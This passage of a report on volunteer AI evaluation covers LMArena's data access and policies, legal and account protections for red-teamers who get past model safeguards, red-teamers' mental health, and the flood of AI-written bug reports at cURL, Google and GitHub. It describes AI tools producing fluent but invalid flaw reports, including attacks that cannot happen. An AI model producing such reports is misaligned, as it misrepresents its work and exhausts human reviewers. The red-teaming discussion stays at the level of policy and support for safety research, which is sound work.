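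Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models that anyone can download shared 29.7%. The shares differed partly because some models appeared more often. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of battles, while the maximum for the small company Reka was 3.3%. Entering more versions of a model also brings in more data. When Cohere went from one version to three, its share of the questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

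To measure how much the data helped, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on different amounts of it and compared each copy with a Meta model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions from the site.

| Share of Arena data in the training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

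The data helped a lot with questions like Arena's but didn't improve general knowledge. LMArena replied that the result is not evidence about the live site because an AI system judged the answers on ArenaHard. That goes too far, since ArenaHard's rankings closely match the live site's, but the gain on the live site could well be smaller.

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for, that its rules on private tests had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It also said that leading models appeared more often because visitors wanted to try them. Visitors do come for the best models, so showing every model equally often would probably drive some visitors away. But letting every developer enter many versions mostly benefits the companies that can produce them.

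### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena has clearly adopted one of them.

| Recommendation | Policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Not adopted. A company may withdraw an unreleased model, and Arena shares the score only with that company. |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Not adopted. Every developer may test several, "subject to our system's constraints". |
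| Retire equal shares of open and closed models | Not adopted. Arena may retire a model when a newer or cheaper one replaces it. |
| Choose models for battles by how uncertain their scores are | Partly adopted. Models usually have equal chances, with more battles for new and leading ones. |
| List every retired model | Adopted. The paper had found 205 models that had almost stopped appearing, while the official list had 47. |

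Arena also made two changes of its own. If a company releases a model after testing it privately, Arena now marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This rule is broader than the one Arena planned in 2025, which covered only companies that tested more than ten versions at once, but Arena no longer says how many votes are enough. A company that launches a model early on Arena must also confirm in writing that the public will get the same model.

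These changes make individual scores more trustworthy. They do little about who gets the data, which is also what Arena now sells.

### Whether people left

No published figure suggests that people left Arena in large numbers, either after it became a company or after the paper.

| When | Monthly users or visitors | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Over 1 million | Balkansky and Reeder |
| September 2025 | Over 3 million | LMArena |
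| January 2026 | 5 million | Sacra |
| June 2026 | 10 million | Sacra |

By October 2026 Arena was claiming tens of millions of visitors a month, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. Chatbots became far more popular over the same period, so the site might have grown faster without the criticism. Monthly figures also could not separate the paper's effect from the new company's, because both appeared in April 2025.

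Voting may not have grown as fast as visits. The 50 million votes cast between May 2025 and early January 2026 average nearly 7 million a month. If the total was 82 million by June, people cast at most 32 million in the next five or six months, or roughly 6 million a month, while the number of visitors doubled. Perhaps the newcomers only wanted a free chatbot. But the published counts are hard to reconcile. LMArena reported just over 2 million votes a month in September 2025, and The Next Web gives an all-time total of only "more than 10 million" evaluations. These figures justify little more than asking Arena for monthly counts.

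Rising use doesn't show that voters approve of the business either. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, told a reporter in 2026 that many people did not realise it made any money and "still see us as like an open-source project". Voters who don't know that Arena sells analysis of their votes can't object to it. Arena could test whether they mind by showing a random half of new visitors a notice about the sales next to the voting buttons, then comparing how often each half votes and returns. Most voters would probably carry on, because they come for the free models. If they did, Arena could offer its critics much better evidence than a visitor count.

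The mix of voters could change even if the total holds steady or grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 specialists who cared about open research leave and 100,000 casual users arrive. The site then has more voters, but fewer who can tell a correct proof from a convincing wrong one.

### Leaving with a copy

Open-source contributors can respond more strongly when an owner changes the terms. In August 2023, HashiCorp replaced the open-source licence of Terraform, a program for managing computer systems, with one that restricted use by competitors. Developers continued the last open version as OpenTofu. In March 2024, the owner of Redis, a widely used database, also dropped its open-source licence. Little more than a week later, some of its regular developers started a copy called Valkey, with support from Amazon, Google and others. Redis offered an open-source licence again in May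 2025, though its owner may have had several reasons.

Contributors in both cases could legally take everything they needed. They also had help from companies that depended on the software and could pay engineers to maintain the copy. Individual Arena voters can leave more easily, by closing a browser tab, but leaving together and starting again would be much harder.

A new site could easily get the code it needs, because Arena's ranking software is public. Old votes would matter less than they first appear to, because models go out of date quickly. Arena lists a model after at least 1,000 votes, and each vote covers two models, so a new site could produce a rough ranking of 50 models with about 25,000 votes, or five votes each from 5,000 people.

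But those people would have to keep coming, and somebody would have to pay for the answers. If one conversation in eight led to a vote, 25,000 votes would take 200,000 conversations. At a hypothetical 5 cents each, those would cost $10,000, and each new model would add to the bill. A university or charity could afford this, but it would find it much harder to get unreleased models, which AI companies lend to Arena because so many people vote there. a16z, one of Arena's investors, considers it a strength that more models attract more users, whose votes attract more models.

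Voters have some choice of company, but no large site belongs to them. A new site can still attract users. Sacra estimates that Design Arena, a rival site, grew from around 3,000 users in July 2025 to about 5.3 million in August 2026. But Design Arena also sells evaluations to AI companies, so a voter who dislikes that business would gain little by moving there. Yupp, another rival, closed in March 2026 after raising $33 million.

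### Commitments to make before incorporating

The founders of a volunteer project have the most freedom to make binding commitments before they take investors' money, because investors may resist any promise that lowers the value of their stake. Promises in a blog post are easy to drop, and LMArena's *Terms of Use Agreement* let the company change its terms at any time at its sole discretion. An organiser can write the commitments into the company's founding documents, or into a contract that a university or charity has the right to enforce.

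| Commitment | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
| Tell volunteers, where they do the work, what the company sells and to whom | Visit the site as a new user and see whether the notice is there |
| Release a random 5% of votes within 90 days, under a permanent open licence | Give each vote a receipt number, and look for known votes in the released data |
| Publish the score of every private test within six months, including withdrawn models | Note the code names that appear after voting, and look for them in the published results |
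| Set one limit on private versions for every developer | Count the code names and match them to developers when the scores come out |
| Publish monthly totals of active volunteers and votes | Compare the totals with the released sample, which should be a twentieth of the votes |
| List every tested company that pays, with a rough amount | Have an independent accountant compare the list with the company's accounts |
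| Give 60 days' notice of any change to these rules | Compare the current rules with dated copies in a web archive |

With receipt numbers, a small group could check a large site. If 100 volunteers record 2,000 votes between them, about 100 of those votes should turn up in a random 5% sample, and chance alone would rarely produce fewer than 80. A much lower count would suggest that the company was releasing less than it had promised, or choosing which votes to release.

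The list of paying companies is the hardest to check, since outsiders have to trust the accountant. They can at least compare how often models from paying and non-paying companies appear in the released votes. The organiser should have to explain a large difference, though it would not prove favouritism, since the companies with the most popular models are also likely to buy the most testing.

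## Protecting volunteers from bans, lawsuits and harmful material

Volunteers who vote on Arena risk very little, but red-teamers who get a chatbot to break its rules have often broken the company's terms of use too. The company may close their accounts or, much more rarely, threaten to sue. It may also stop them from publishing. The chatbot's answers can also be upsetting to read.

The risks of bans, lawsuits and exposure to harmful material count as costs in Lerner and Tirole's condition for taking part. Reducing them is often cheaper for an organiser than offering a bigger reward. In this invented example, a volunteer would gain $150 from a risk-free event.

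| Risk | Expected cost without protection | What the organiser does | Expected cost with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing an account | 5% × $2,000 = $100 | Lends an account, so a ban wastes only $100 of the volunteer's time | 5% × $100 = $5 |
| A legal threat | 0.5% × $20,000 = $100 | Gets the company's written permission | 0.05% × $20,000 = $10 |
| No right to publish | 50% × $80 = $40 | Agrees a publication date with the company | 10% × $80 = $8 |
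| Distress | 20% × $200 = $40 | Lets people choose their topics and stop early | 10% × $100 = $10 |
| **Total** | **$280** | | **$33** |

Protection raises the volunteer's net benefit from −$130, which would keep her from taking part, to +$117. Lending her an account makes a ban much less harmful to her, though no less likely. Real volunteers can't put figures on these risks, and some will stay away because nobody has told them whether the testing is allowed.

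### Bans and lawsuits

Most AI companies' terms of use forbid much of what red-teamers do, such as getting round a model's safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during research in the public interest. The paper withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, but it described an artist who found that Midjourney's image generator copied existing work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Suspended users can lose hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and a company may also block their credit card and email address. Only three of the seven companies reviewed in the paper seemed to have an appeals process.

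Banned testers may lose more than a subscription, because many use the same account for their jobs or studies. An organiser should therefore provide accounts that the company has approved for the event. Downloadable models avoid account bans, and Longpre and colleagues give this as one reason Meta's Llama models are popular among researchers.

Legal exposure is harder to judge, because it is unclear how far two US laws cover a cleverly worded question to a chatbot. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without permission or goes beyond the permission they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who bypasses a technical lock on copyrighted work.

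Companies have used such laws against people who study software security, but the AI examples in the paper are milder. Midjourney's terms warned users whose copyright infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". When OpenAI tried to get a copyright suit by the *New York Times* dismissed, it argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. Neither company was suing a volunteer over an honest test, and such a lawsuit is probably unlikely. But defending even a weak one could cost more than a volunteer would ever gain from testing, so a small chance of being sued may be enough to put people off.

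A company can't give anyone permission to commit a crime. Asking a model for certain material, especially images and video, can be illegal whatever the reason, so organisers should leave it out of volunteer events.

### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two promises, which they call safe harbours.

- **Legal:** the company will not sue or threaten anyone who tests in good faith and follows its disclosure rules. It treats the testing as authorised, and if somebody else sues the tester, it will make known that the research was in good faith.
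- **Technical:** the company will make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts that people use for such research. It offers independent review of research proposals and a way to appeal, and it restores accounts that it suspended by mistake.

In return for this protection, testers stay within the systems the company has listed, leave other people's data alone and don't disrupt the service. They report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company must not be the only judge of whether a tester acted in good faith. Meta's and Anthropic's promises to security researchers did not meet this condition at the time.

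The evidence that fear deters research is thin, as the paper draws it from informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues. They described researchers who chose milder topics over dangerous ones, delayed publication or shared findings only with close contacts. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that people worry about their chances of a job at the companies they test. This would matter most to volunteers who test to show employers their ability.

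Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaves out anyone who was too worried to start, so it can't show how many more volunteers a safe harbour would bring in. They also say that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, so some of the fear may have been excessive. An organiser who has obtained a safe harbour promise could test whether it attracts volunteers by mentioning it in a random half of the invitations and comparing sign-ups.

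Attackers could also claim to be testing in good faith. Longpre and colleagues reply that testers have to justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary. Someone who used a flaw to harm other people would have broken the rules and get no protection. This answer works well for lawsuits, because waiting for the facts does little harm.

This argument is less convincing for bans. A company closes an account to stop an attack in progress, and a volunteer and a criminal may be typing the same thing. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, or that independent reviewers could hear appeals. Advance approval is safer for the company but could exclude self-taught testers with no university affiliation. The organiser of a volunteer project could vouch for these testers, as long as the organiser knows who they are and the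 company can identify their accounts.

An attacker might still get approved, report a minor flaw and hide a serious one. But attackers can already open ordinary accounts and hide what they find, so the promise should add little danger if the company still monitors approved accounts.

### What companies and governments have adopted

OpenAI responded first, extending its existing safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal, but it left some doubt about what this covered. In February 2025, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

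On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that organisations can adopt. An organisation that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, grants limited exemptions from its terms of use, and supports researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. The promise covers only AI systems the organisation owns or controls. HackerOne named no adopters at the launch, and the announcement does not mention restoring suspended accounts.

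HackerOne also has an older safe harbour for ordinary security research, which is on by default for new programmes. Companies have to choose the AI version separately, so a volunteer who sees a safe-harbour badge should check which one it is. According to HackerOne's guidance, a company should not decide alone whether somebody acted in good faith, and may not withdraw the protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should refer to best practices and standards. That is better than leaving the decision to the company, but a volunteer would be safer with a named person to settle the dispute.

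Under its ordinary security programme, GitHub passes the substance of a report to another affected company only after that company commits not to take legal action against the researcher. It shares the researcher's name only with written permission. AI companies could copy both rules, since many products run on another company's model.

US government protection applies mainly to security research. In 2022, the Department of Justice said it would no longer seek charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. This policy does not stop a company from suing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) notes that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but not AI safety research. In October 2024, US officials rejected a request to exempt research on generative AI from section 1201. A volunteer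 who wants to show that a chatbot gives racist answers therefore depends mostly on the company's own promise of protection.

### Reporting one flaw to several companies

A weakness in one company's model may also exist in others. To address this, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes that testers follow shared rules and use a standard report form. Each company would run a disclosure programme that accepts many kinds of flaw and includes a safe harbour. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect. HackerOne lists the paper among the recommendations its AI safe harbour aligns with.

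Filing a single shared report could save volunteers a lot of dull work. If a flaw affects eight companies and each company's form takes 40 minutes, reporting it to each one separately takes more than five hours, while a shared report takes 40 minutes.

A coordinator could also reduce volunteers' legal risk. One company's promise of legal protection doesn't cover tests on another company's model, so a volunteer who checks whether a flaw also exists there may lose that protection. The coordinator could ask the second company to run the check itself.

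But more people would learn about a dangerous flaw before anyone had fixed it, and the slowest company could hold up publication. A common deadline would limit the delay, and the coordinator could keep a list of everyone who has received the report.

### What a non-disclosure agreement costs

Companies use non-disclosure agreements, which are contracts to keep information secret, when they let outsiders try unreleased models or models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays people who find general ways to get past the filters that block dangerous biological information. Its terms in May 2026 were as follows.

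| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Access | Free use of a copy of the latest model and its filters, for authorised red-teaming only. Anthropic sometimes also invites tests of filters that it has not launched. |
| Payment | Up to $35,000 for each new general method. Anthropic alone decides what qualifies. |
| What participants may disclose | That the programme exists, and that Anthropic selected them for it |
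| What they need permission to disclose | Any flaw, even after Anthropic has fixed it; the test questions; details of the models and filters; other participants' identities |
| Data | Anthropic may use, store, share and publish everything participants submit, indefinitely |

This is a fair bargain for participants who mainly want money or access, but a poor one for those who want to show their ability. Without further permission, participants can tell an employer only that Anthropic selected them, whether they earned $35,000 or found nothing. Newcomers also can't learn from earlier participants' reports. Anthropic has a good reason to hide a method of getting dangerous information while it still works. That reason is weaker once the method stops working, though an old method may still help someone find a new one.

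Several compromises would give volunteers more without revealing much. A public statement that a named person reported, say, three valid flaws should be the easiest to get, because it reveals nothing about how the model works. Delayed publication can also work for an unreleased model if the 90 days start on the release date. People who have signed the same agreement could also explain their methods to one another in a closed seminar.

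The organiser should also ask for a written exception that lets people talk about how the work affected them. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) suggests that existing agreements may not prohibit such conversations, but a worried volunteer is unlikely to rely on that possibility.

### How red-teaming affects mental health

Little of the research on red-teamers' mental health covers volunteers. Kim and colleagues measured the effects most directly, by giving their 20 paid participants the same questionnaires before and after 45 minutes of searching for prejudice against people like themselves. Distress and negative feelings rose a lot on average. Participants' self-esteem did not change significantly, but they felt that others thought less of their group. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five participants because of reactions that included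 a pounding heart, shame and a sense that the future might not turn out well.

Five out of 20 is 25%, but with so few people the true rate could be from about 9% to 49%. The study had no comparison group. It also didn't repeat the questionnaires later, so it can't show how long the distress lasted. The researchers gave participants contact details for free counselling, and nobody reported sustained distress. The rate may well be lower among people who test for something less personal. Kim and colleagues had turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so the rate could be higher at an event without screening.

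Fourteen of the 20 also said 45 minutes was too short. People can be upset and still want to carry on, so an organiser shouldn't assume a keen volunteer is fine.

In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) studied people who do this kind of work for a living. They surveyed 67 workers and interviewed 22 in the summer of 2023, but only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did red-teaming. The others moderated content or labelled data. Some described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts or moral injury, which is distress from acting against one's own values. Being better at making a model produce harmful answers could make people feel worse about themselves.

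Still, nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare in the survey. In later workshops, Zhang and colleagues presented 11 problems to 14 workers, and moral injury was among the three that drew the least agreement. Moral injury seems to be a serious problem for some people but not one that most should expect. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an earlier study by Anthropic, also reported that people generally enjoyed reviewing red-team conversations.

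The most alarming figures come from content moderators, who decide which posts a website should remove. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators employed by international contractors and studied 45 people in the United States who worked as moderators, data labellers or technical support workers. In both samples, about 26% of the moderators had scores suggesting post-traumatic stress disorder, and 42% to 49% had scores suggesting depression.

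These rates should not be applied to volunteers. The international survey only included moderators who had worked at least six hours a week over three months, while a participant at DEF CON in 2023 had 50 minutes. Moderators may also see images of real violence, whereas many red-teamers read machine-generated text.

Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teaming could be worse in one respect, because the tester plays the attacker instead of only looking at the result. Part of their evidence concerns soldiers and slaughterhouse workers, whose experience is very different from typing to a chatbot. A closer comparison is an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual character. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real, but the signs were weaker when she communicated only by text.

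Findings about working conditions may apply to volunteers better than the rates of illness do. Gauthier and colleagues found more severe depression among moderators who thought their employer cared less about well-being. Depression may also make people judge an employer more harshly, but an organiser loses little by acting on the finding.

### What seems to help

Pendse and colleagues collected no new data. They borrow their advice from actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators. Actors, for example, have routines for leaving a role behind, and a red-teamer could do the same by using a separate username and chat program for attacks. They also suggest varying testers' tasks, discussing how a session felt as well as what worked, and telling testers which safety features resulted from their reports.

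They also recommend paying experienced red-teamers to support others. They cite a survey of moderators in which people who talked to colleagues had less distress, but people who used mental health services did not. This suggests that a volunteer project with no money for therapists can still help its volunteers by giving them colleagues to talk to. It doesn't show that counselling fails, because the most distressed people may be the most likely to seek professional help.

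Zhang and colleagues found that a list of ready-made prompts can also help. One red-teamer valued being able to think "okay, I didn't come up with this". Volunteers who come for the creative part of the work may not want such a list, so the organiser should make it optional. Neither group tested its advice in a trial with red-teamers, so all of this advice is informed guesswork.

### What staff have and volunteers lack

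| | Salaried red-teamer | Volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to test | Comes with the job | Depends on the company's terms or the organiser's agreement |
| Accounts | The employer's | Often their own |
| Counselling | Often available through an employee assistance programme | Whatever the organiser provides |
| Income if the work becomes too much | Usually some job security | None from the testing |
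| Freedom to refuse a task | Sometimes limited | Complete, if the organiser makes it clear |

Volunteers' one advantage, as the last row shows, is that they can refuse red-teaming work. Gillespie and colleagues note that employees may not be in a position to refuse. Contractors may also have to do the work, but without an employee's benefits. One worker told Zhang and colleagues that well-being sessions "are not for vendors".

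People may not use the support they are offered. All nine red-teamers in the survey by Zhang and colleagues had access to professional support, but only five had used it. Gillespie and colleagues criticise organisers who conclude that an event was safe because nobody visited the on-call therapists, since people may be too embarrassed to go. Some may also fear that the organiser will find out. A volunteer project should therefore name a support contact who has no say over prizes or future invitations.

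### A checklist

The first steps come before recruitment because an organiser who can't complete them should change the system or the task.

Before the exercise:

1. Get the company's written permission for named systems, tasks and dates, with a promise not to sue or ban anyone who follows the rules. If it refuses, use a downloadable model whose licence allows the tests.
2. Remove every task that could produce illegal material, and have a lawyer check the rules in the countries where volunteers live.
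3. Provide approved accounts, so that nobody risks their own.
4. Agree what volunteers may publish and when, and what proof of their work they will receive.
5. Describe the material plainly in the invitation, and let people choose or refuse subjects in private.
6. Name one contact for bans and legal letters, and another for distress.

During the exercise:

7. Keep sessions on upsetting subjects short, and put breaks in the timetable so that nobody has to ask for one.
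8. Let people stop or change task without giving a reason. Kim and colleagues promised full payment to anyone who left early, and a volunteer should likewise keep credit for finished work.
9. Log who tested what and when. If the company suspends an account, the log will help to show good faith.
10. Tell anyone who comes across real personal data to stop, report it at once and delete their copies.

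After the exercise:

11. Hold a short conversation about how the session felt before discussing scores.
12. Send the findings to every affected company through an agreed channel.
13. Write privately to all participants the next day and again two weeks later, including those who left early.
14. Appeal against any bans, send out the promised proof of work, and tell volunteers what each company fixed.
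15. Publish on the agreed date.

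## Handling submissions written by AI

Reviewers need protection too, mostly from overwork. An AI system can write a convincing report of a flaw in minutes, but checking it still takes a person about as long as before. Bug bounties ran into this problem early because anyone can submit and every valid report may earn money. In 2026, several cut their rewards or stopped taking reports.

### Bug bounties in 2026

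| Date | Programme | What changed | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | cURL | Stopped paying for reports | To remove the incentive to make up flaws |
| March | Google's open-source programme | Demanded stronger proof and dropped some smaller rewards | A surge of AI-written reports |
| Spring | Internet Bug Bounty | Paused submissions | More reports than recipients could check and fix |
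| 27 July | GitHub | Split into a public part and a better-paid invited part | A growing queue and too many poor reports |
| 1 October | Google's open-source programme | Stopped taking reports of product flaws | Most automated reports were invalid |

The Internet Bug Bounty had paid cURL's rewards for years. HackerOne announced its pause, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026).

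GitHub first tried raising its standards. In May it began requiring a working demonstration of harm with every report and replaced payments for minor improvements with branded gifts. It also said it had no objection to AI tools as long as a person checked the results before sending them.

The split followed in July. To join the invited group, a researcher needs one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings, according to GitHub (2026). Invited researchers get faster replies and at least $30,000 for a critical flaw, compared with $10,000 in the public programme. The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) calculates that public rewards fell by at least half at every level.

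Google's bug bounty programme covers free software that it releases, such as the programming language Go. Some of the reports Google was receiving in March explained attacks that could not happen, and others identified real mistakes in code that never runs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). In October Google said that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid, and promised an update in early 2027 (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

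The freeze was only partial. Google still accepts reports about its software supply chain, and its other bounties remain open (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Reports are also not getting worse everywhere. HackerOne had its busiest quarter on record between July and September, but the ratio of useful to useless reports was improving (Lee, 2026, *Navigating the AI Wave*).

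### What happened at cURL

cURL, a free program for transferring data, has perhaps 30 billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has written about its reports in unusual detail. In the posts collected with *The pressure*, he says the bounty started in 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. More than 15% of reports used to be valid, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%.

Stenberg had already asked people to declare their use of AI. He ended the payments because they stopped admitting to it after three or four reports, and anyone he banned could open a new account.

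After cURL stopped offering rewards, it received fewer reports at first, though some were still worthless (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 12 February 2026). Stenberg couldn't tell why the number had fallen, because cURL had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. It moved back on 1 March, still without rewards. By late April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Nearly all were written with AI, but 15% to 16% were valid (Stenberg, *High-Quality Chaos*, 2026).

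Better AI tools probably explain much of the improvement, since maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend. Ending the bounty may also have driven away people who were guessing for money. But money doesn't fully explain the earlier flood of reports, because the paid programmes for Ruby, Node and Rails had no meaningful increase while cURL's reports rose sharply. An organiser who drops prizes should therefore not count on a lasting fall in submissions.

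As reports improved, the work of handling valid ones became overwhelming. With twice as many reports and at least three times the share of valid ones, cURL was confirming roughly six times as many flaws as in 2025. For each flaw, someone had to write a fix, work out when the mistake entered the code and publish a warning. Stenberg spent almost all his days on this work, and his wife told him she was worried about his hours. Yet none of the flaws found in the past few years was above medium severity. Participants at a forum held by the CVE Program (2026), which catalogues software flaws, likewise stressed that more flaws do not necessarily mean more danger.

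cURL then closed to security reports from 1 July to 3 August, and announced the dates two weeks ahead in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). The maintainers went back to work they enjoyed, and felt relief within days. One person emailed a report anyway, and Stenberg ignored it. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026) he calls the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while, although he did not yet know whether attackers had gained anything or how many reports people had saved up for August.

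A volunteer project can copy this more safely if it tests downloadable models or maintains benchmark questions, because a month's delay in that work seldom hurts anyone. A project whose volunteers look for dangerous flaws in live products should keep an emergency contact.

### What a flood costs reviewers

In this example with invented numbers, a reviewer takes 30 minutes to check a report.

| Reports | Valid | Reviewing time | Time per valid report |
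|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 50 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 500 | 25 | 250 hours | 10 hours |
| 500 | 150 | 250 hours | 1.7 hours |

The 5% of valid reports in the second row is about what cURL had in 2025. The 30 minutes per report is realistic, perhaps low, because Elastic, a software company that receives 600 to 850 reports a year, says a senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for each.

Suppose ten volunteers can each spare five hours. In the first row, they can check every report and find all 30 valid ones. In the second, they can check only 100 of the 500 reports. If they pick these at random, they will find about 5 valid ones, a sixth as many as in the first row, although the project received almost as many. In the third, they will find 30 again, but another 120 valid reports will go unread and their senders will hear nothing.

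People who send AI-written reports in bulk leave the work of checking them to reviewers, and can earn more than careful testers. If an AI-written report takes five minutes and has a 2% chance of earning $250, the sender makes an average of $5 per report, or $60 an hour. A careful tester who spends ten hours on a report with a 60% chance of the same reward averages $15 an hour. If each report takes 30 minutes to review, reviewers spend an average of 25 hours for every reward the bulk sender earns, compared with 50 minutes for the careful tester.

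Volunteer projects without prizes have a milder version of the same problem. Co-authorship for an accepted benchmark question can attract people who submit hundreds of AI-generated questions and hope that one gets through. These questions may take even longer to check than security reports, because the reviewer has to work out the right answer.

The most experienced volunteers do the reviewing, and they are also the hardest to replace. A newcomer can generate a report on the first day but can't judge whether somebody else's is wrong. Reviewers used to be able to spot a careless report by its clumsy writing, but AI-written reports are usually long, detailed and fluent. Reviewing them also leaves less time for answering beginners.

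### What a submission still says about its author

A valid report used to be good evidence of skill because few people could produce one. In the earlier signalling example, hard work lost most of its value once other people could often succeed without it. AI tools can have this effect without making the task easier.

AI has already made rankings harder to interpret, because an employer who sees a person's name near the top can't tell how much of the work that person did. XBOW, an AI tool that searches for security flaws, topped HackerOne's US leaderboard after reporting 285 of them, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*.

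Using AI tools well is also a skill. Someone who sends in ten valid AI-assisted reports and no invalid ones has probably checked them carefully, which most senders don't do. The share of a person's reports that are valid is now more informative than the number of reports, though an organiser can publish both.

Newcomers lose the most when reports become a weaker signal of skill, because they have no track record from before AI tools appeared. GitHub's invited group makes a good record even more valuable. Letting beginners earn credit for confirming other people's reports would give them another way to build a record.

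### What AI tools do for newcomers and reviewers

AI also helps people do valid work they could not have done alone. When cURL ended its bounty, Stenberg knew of over a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. A developer of HAProxy, another free program, commented under Stenberg's April post that some of the bugs people were now reporting were more than ten years old.

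Intigriti, a bug-bounty platform, has had a sharp rise in first-time submitters since September 2025. New researchers also send more reports in their first 30 days than newcomers did a year earlier. Intigriti infers that AI has probably made it easier to start. However, these figures don't measure the quality of the reports.

Reviewers can use AI as well. A maintainer writing in Adventures in Nodeland uses an AI agent to help answer reports. He says the job is usually to explain to another AI that the behaviour is outside the threat model (the list of attacks a program should resist). An organiser can avoid some of this work by publishing a short list of what does not count as a flaw, which people can paste into their own tools.

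Elastic built an agent that sorts reports for $2 each and agrees with human decisions 85% of the time. Kakavas says in *Agents vs. agents* that the company calibrated it on 3,300 real reports. At that price, the agent would sort the 500 reports in the example for $1,000, work that would take people 250 hours.

The agreement rate alone is a poor measure of whether a screen is safe to use. If only 25 of 500 reports are valid, a program that rejects everything will match a perfect reviewer's decisions 95% of the time. A screen that rejects 90% of the invalid reports and mistakenly rejects 10% of the valid ones will match only 90% of the time. But it is more useful, because it leaves reviewers 35 hours of work on about 70 reports, including 22 or 23 of the valid ones.

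An organiser should therefore measure how many valid reports a screen rejects. One easy test is to lightly reword 20 old reports that reviewers have already confirmed, mix them in with new submissions, and count how many the screen rejects. Elastic sensibly leaves the final decision to a person, but this only helps if that person looks at some of the rejected reports.

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Whom it deters | Whom it may shut out |
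|---|---|---|
| Invitation only | Nearly all careless senders | Capable people nobody has heard of |
| A refundable deposit | Anyone who sends many guesses | People with little money or no suitable bank card |
| A limit on reports from people without a record | Bulk senders, unless they can open new accounts | Beginners whose first few reports fail |
| Steps that a reviewer can repeat | People who haven't checked their own reports | People who saw a real failure but can't make it happen again |
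| Automated screening | Few people, though it saves reviewers time | Authors of valid but unusual reports |
| A person directing each agent | People who leave many agents running unattended | Researchers who study what agents do alone |

Required steps are the best place to start, because they apply equally to everybody and teach beginners how to test. XBOW's success supports this. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the project, attributes that success to checking findings with ordinary software that gives the same result every time, instead of relying on a language model's assessment. An organiser of AI tests can partly do the same by having software repeat each reported conversation ten times. The software can confirm that the model gives the same answer, but a person still has to decide whether the answer is harmful.

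Limits on newcomers work well if they aren't too tight. GitHub uses a HackerOne score based on a person's past reports, and people below the threshold get up to four initial submissions. Suppose one valid report among those four is enough to continue. A bulk sender whose reports are each 2% likely to be valid has an 8% chance of getting through, while a promising beginner whose reports are each 30% likely to be valid has a 76% chance. The limit would still turn away about one promising beginner in four, but the organiser could let them earn another try by confirming someone else's report.

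With a $10 deposit that people lose if their report is invalid, the bulk sender in the earlier example would lose an average of $4.80 per report, while the careful tester would still make $146. But Stenberg decided against charging cURL's reporters because international payments and refunds would create more work, and because the fee would discourage some people with real findings. Deposits are even less suitable for unpaid volunteers, since few people will pay to work for free.

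Accepting submissions only by invitation protects reviewers most but is the worst option for recruitment. GitHub partly avoids the recruitment problem by keeping its public programme as a way into the invited one. A volunteer project that closes to the public completely will slowly run out of people, and it will miss the outsiders who have done best in some contests.

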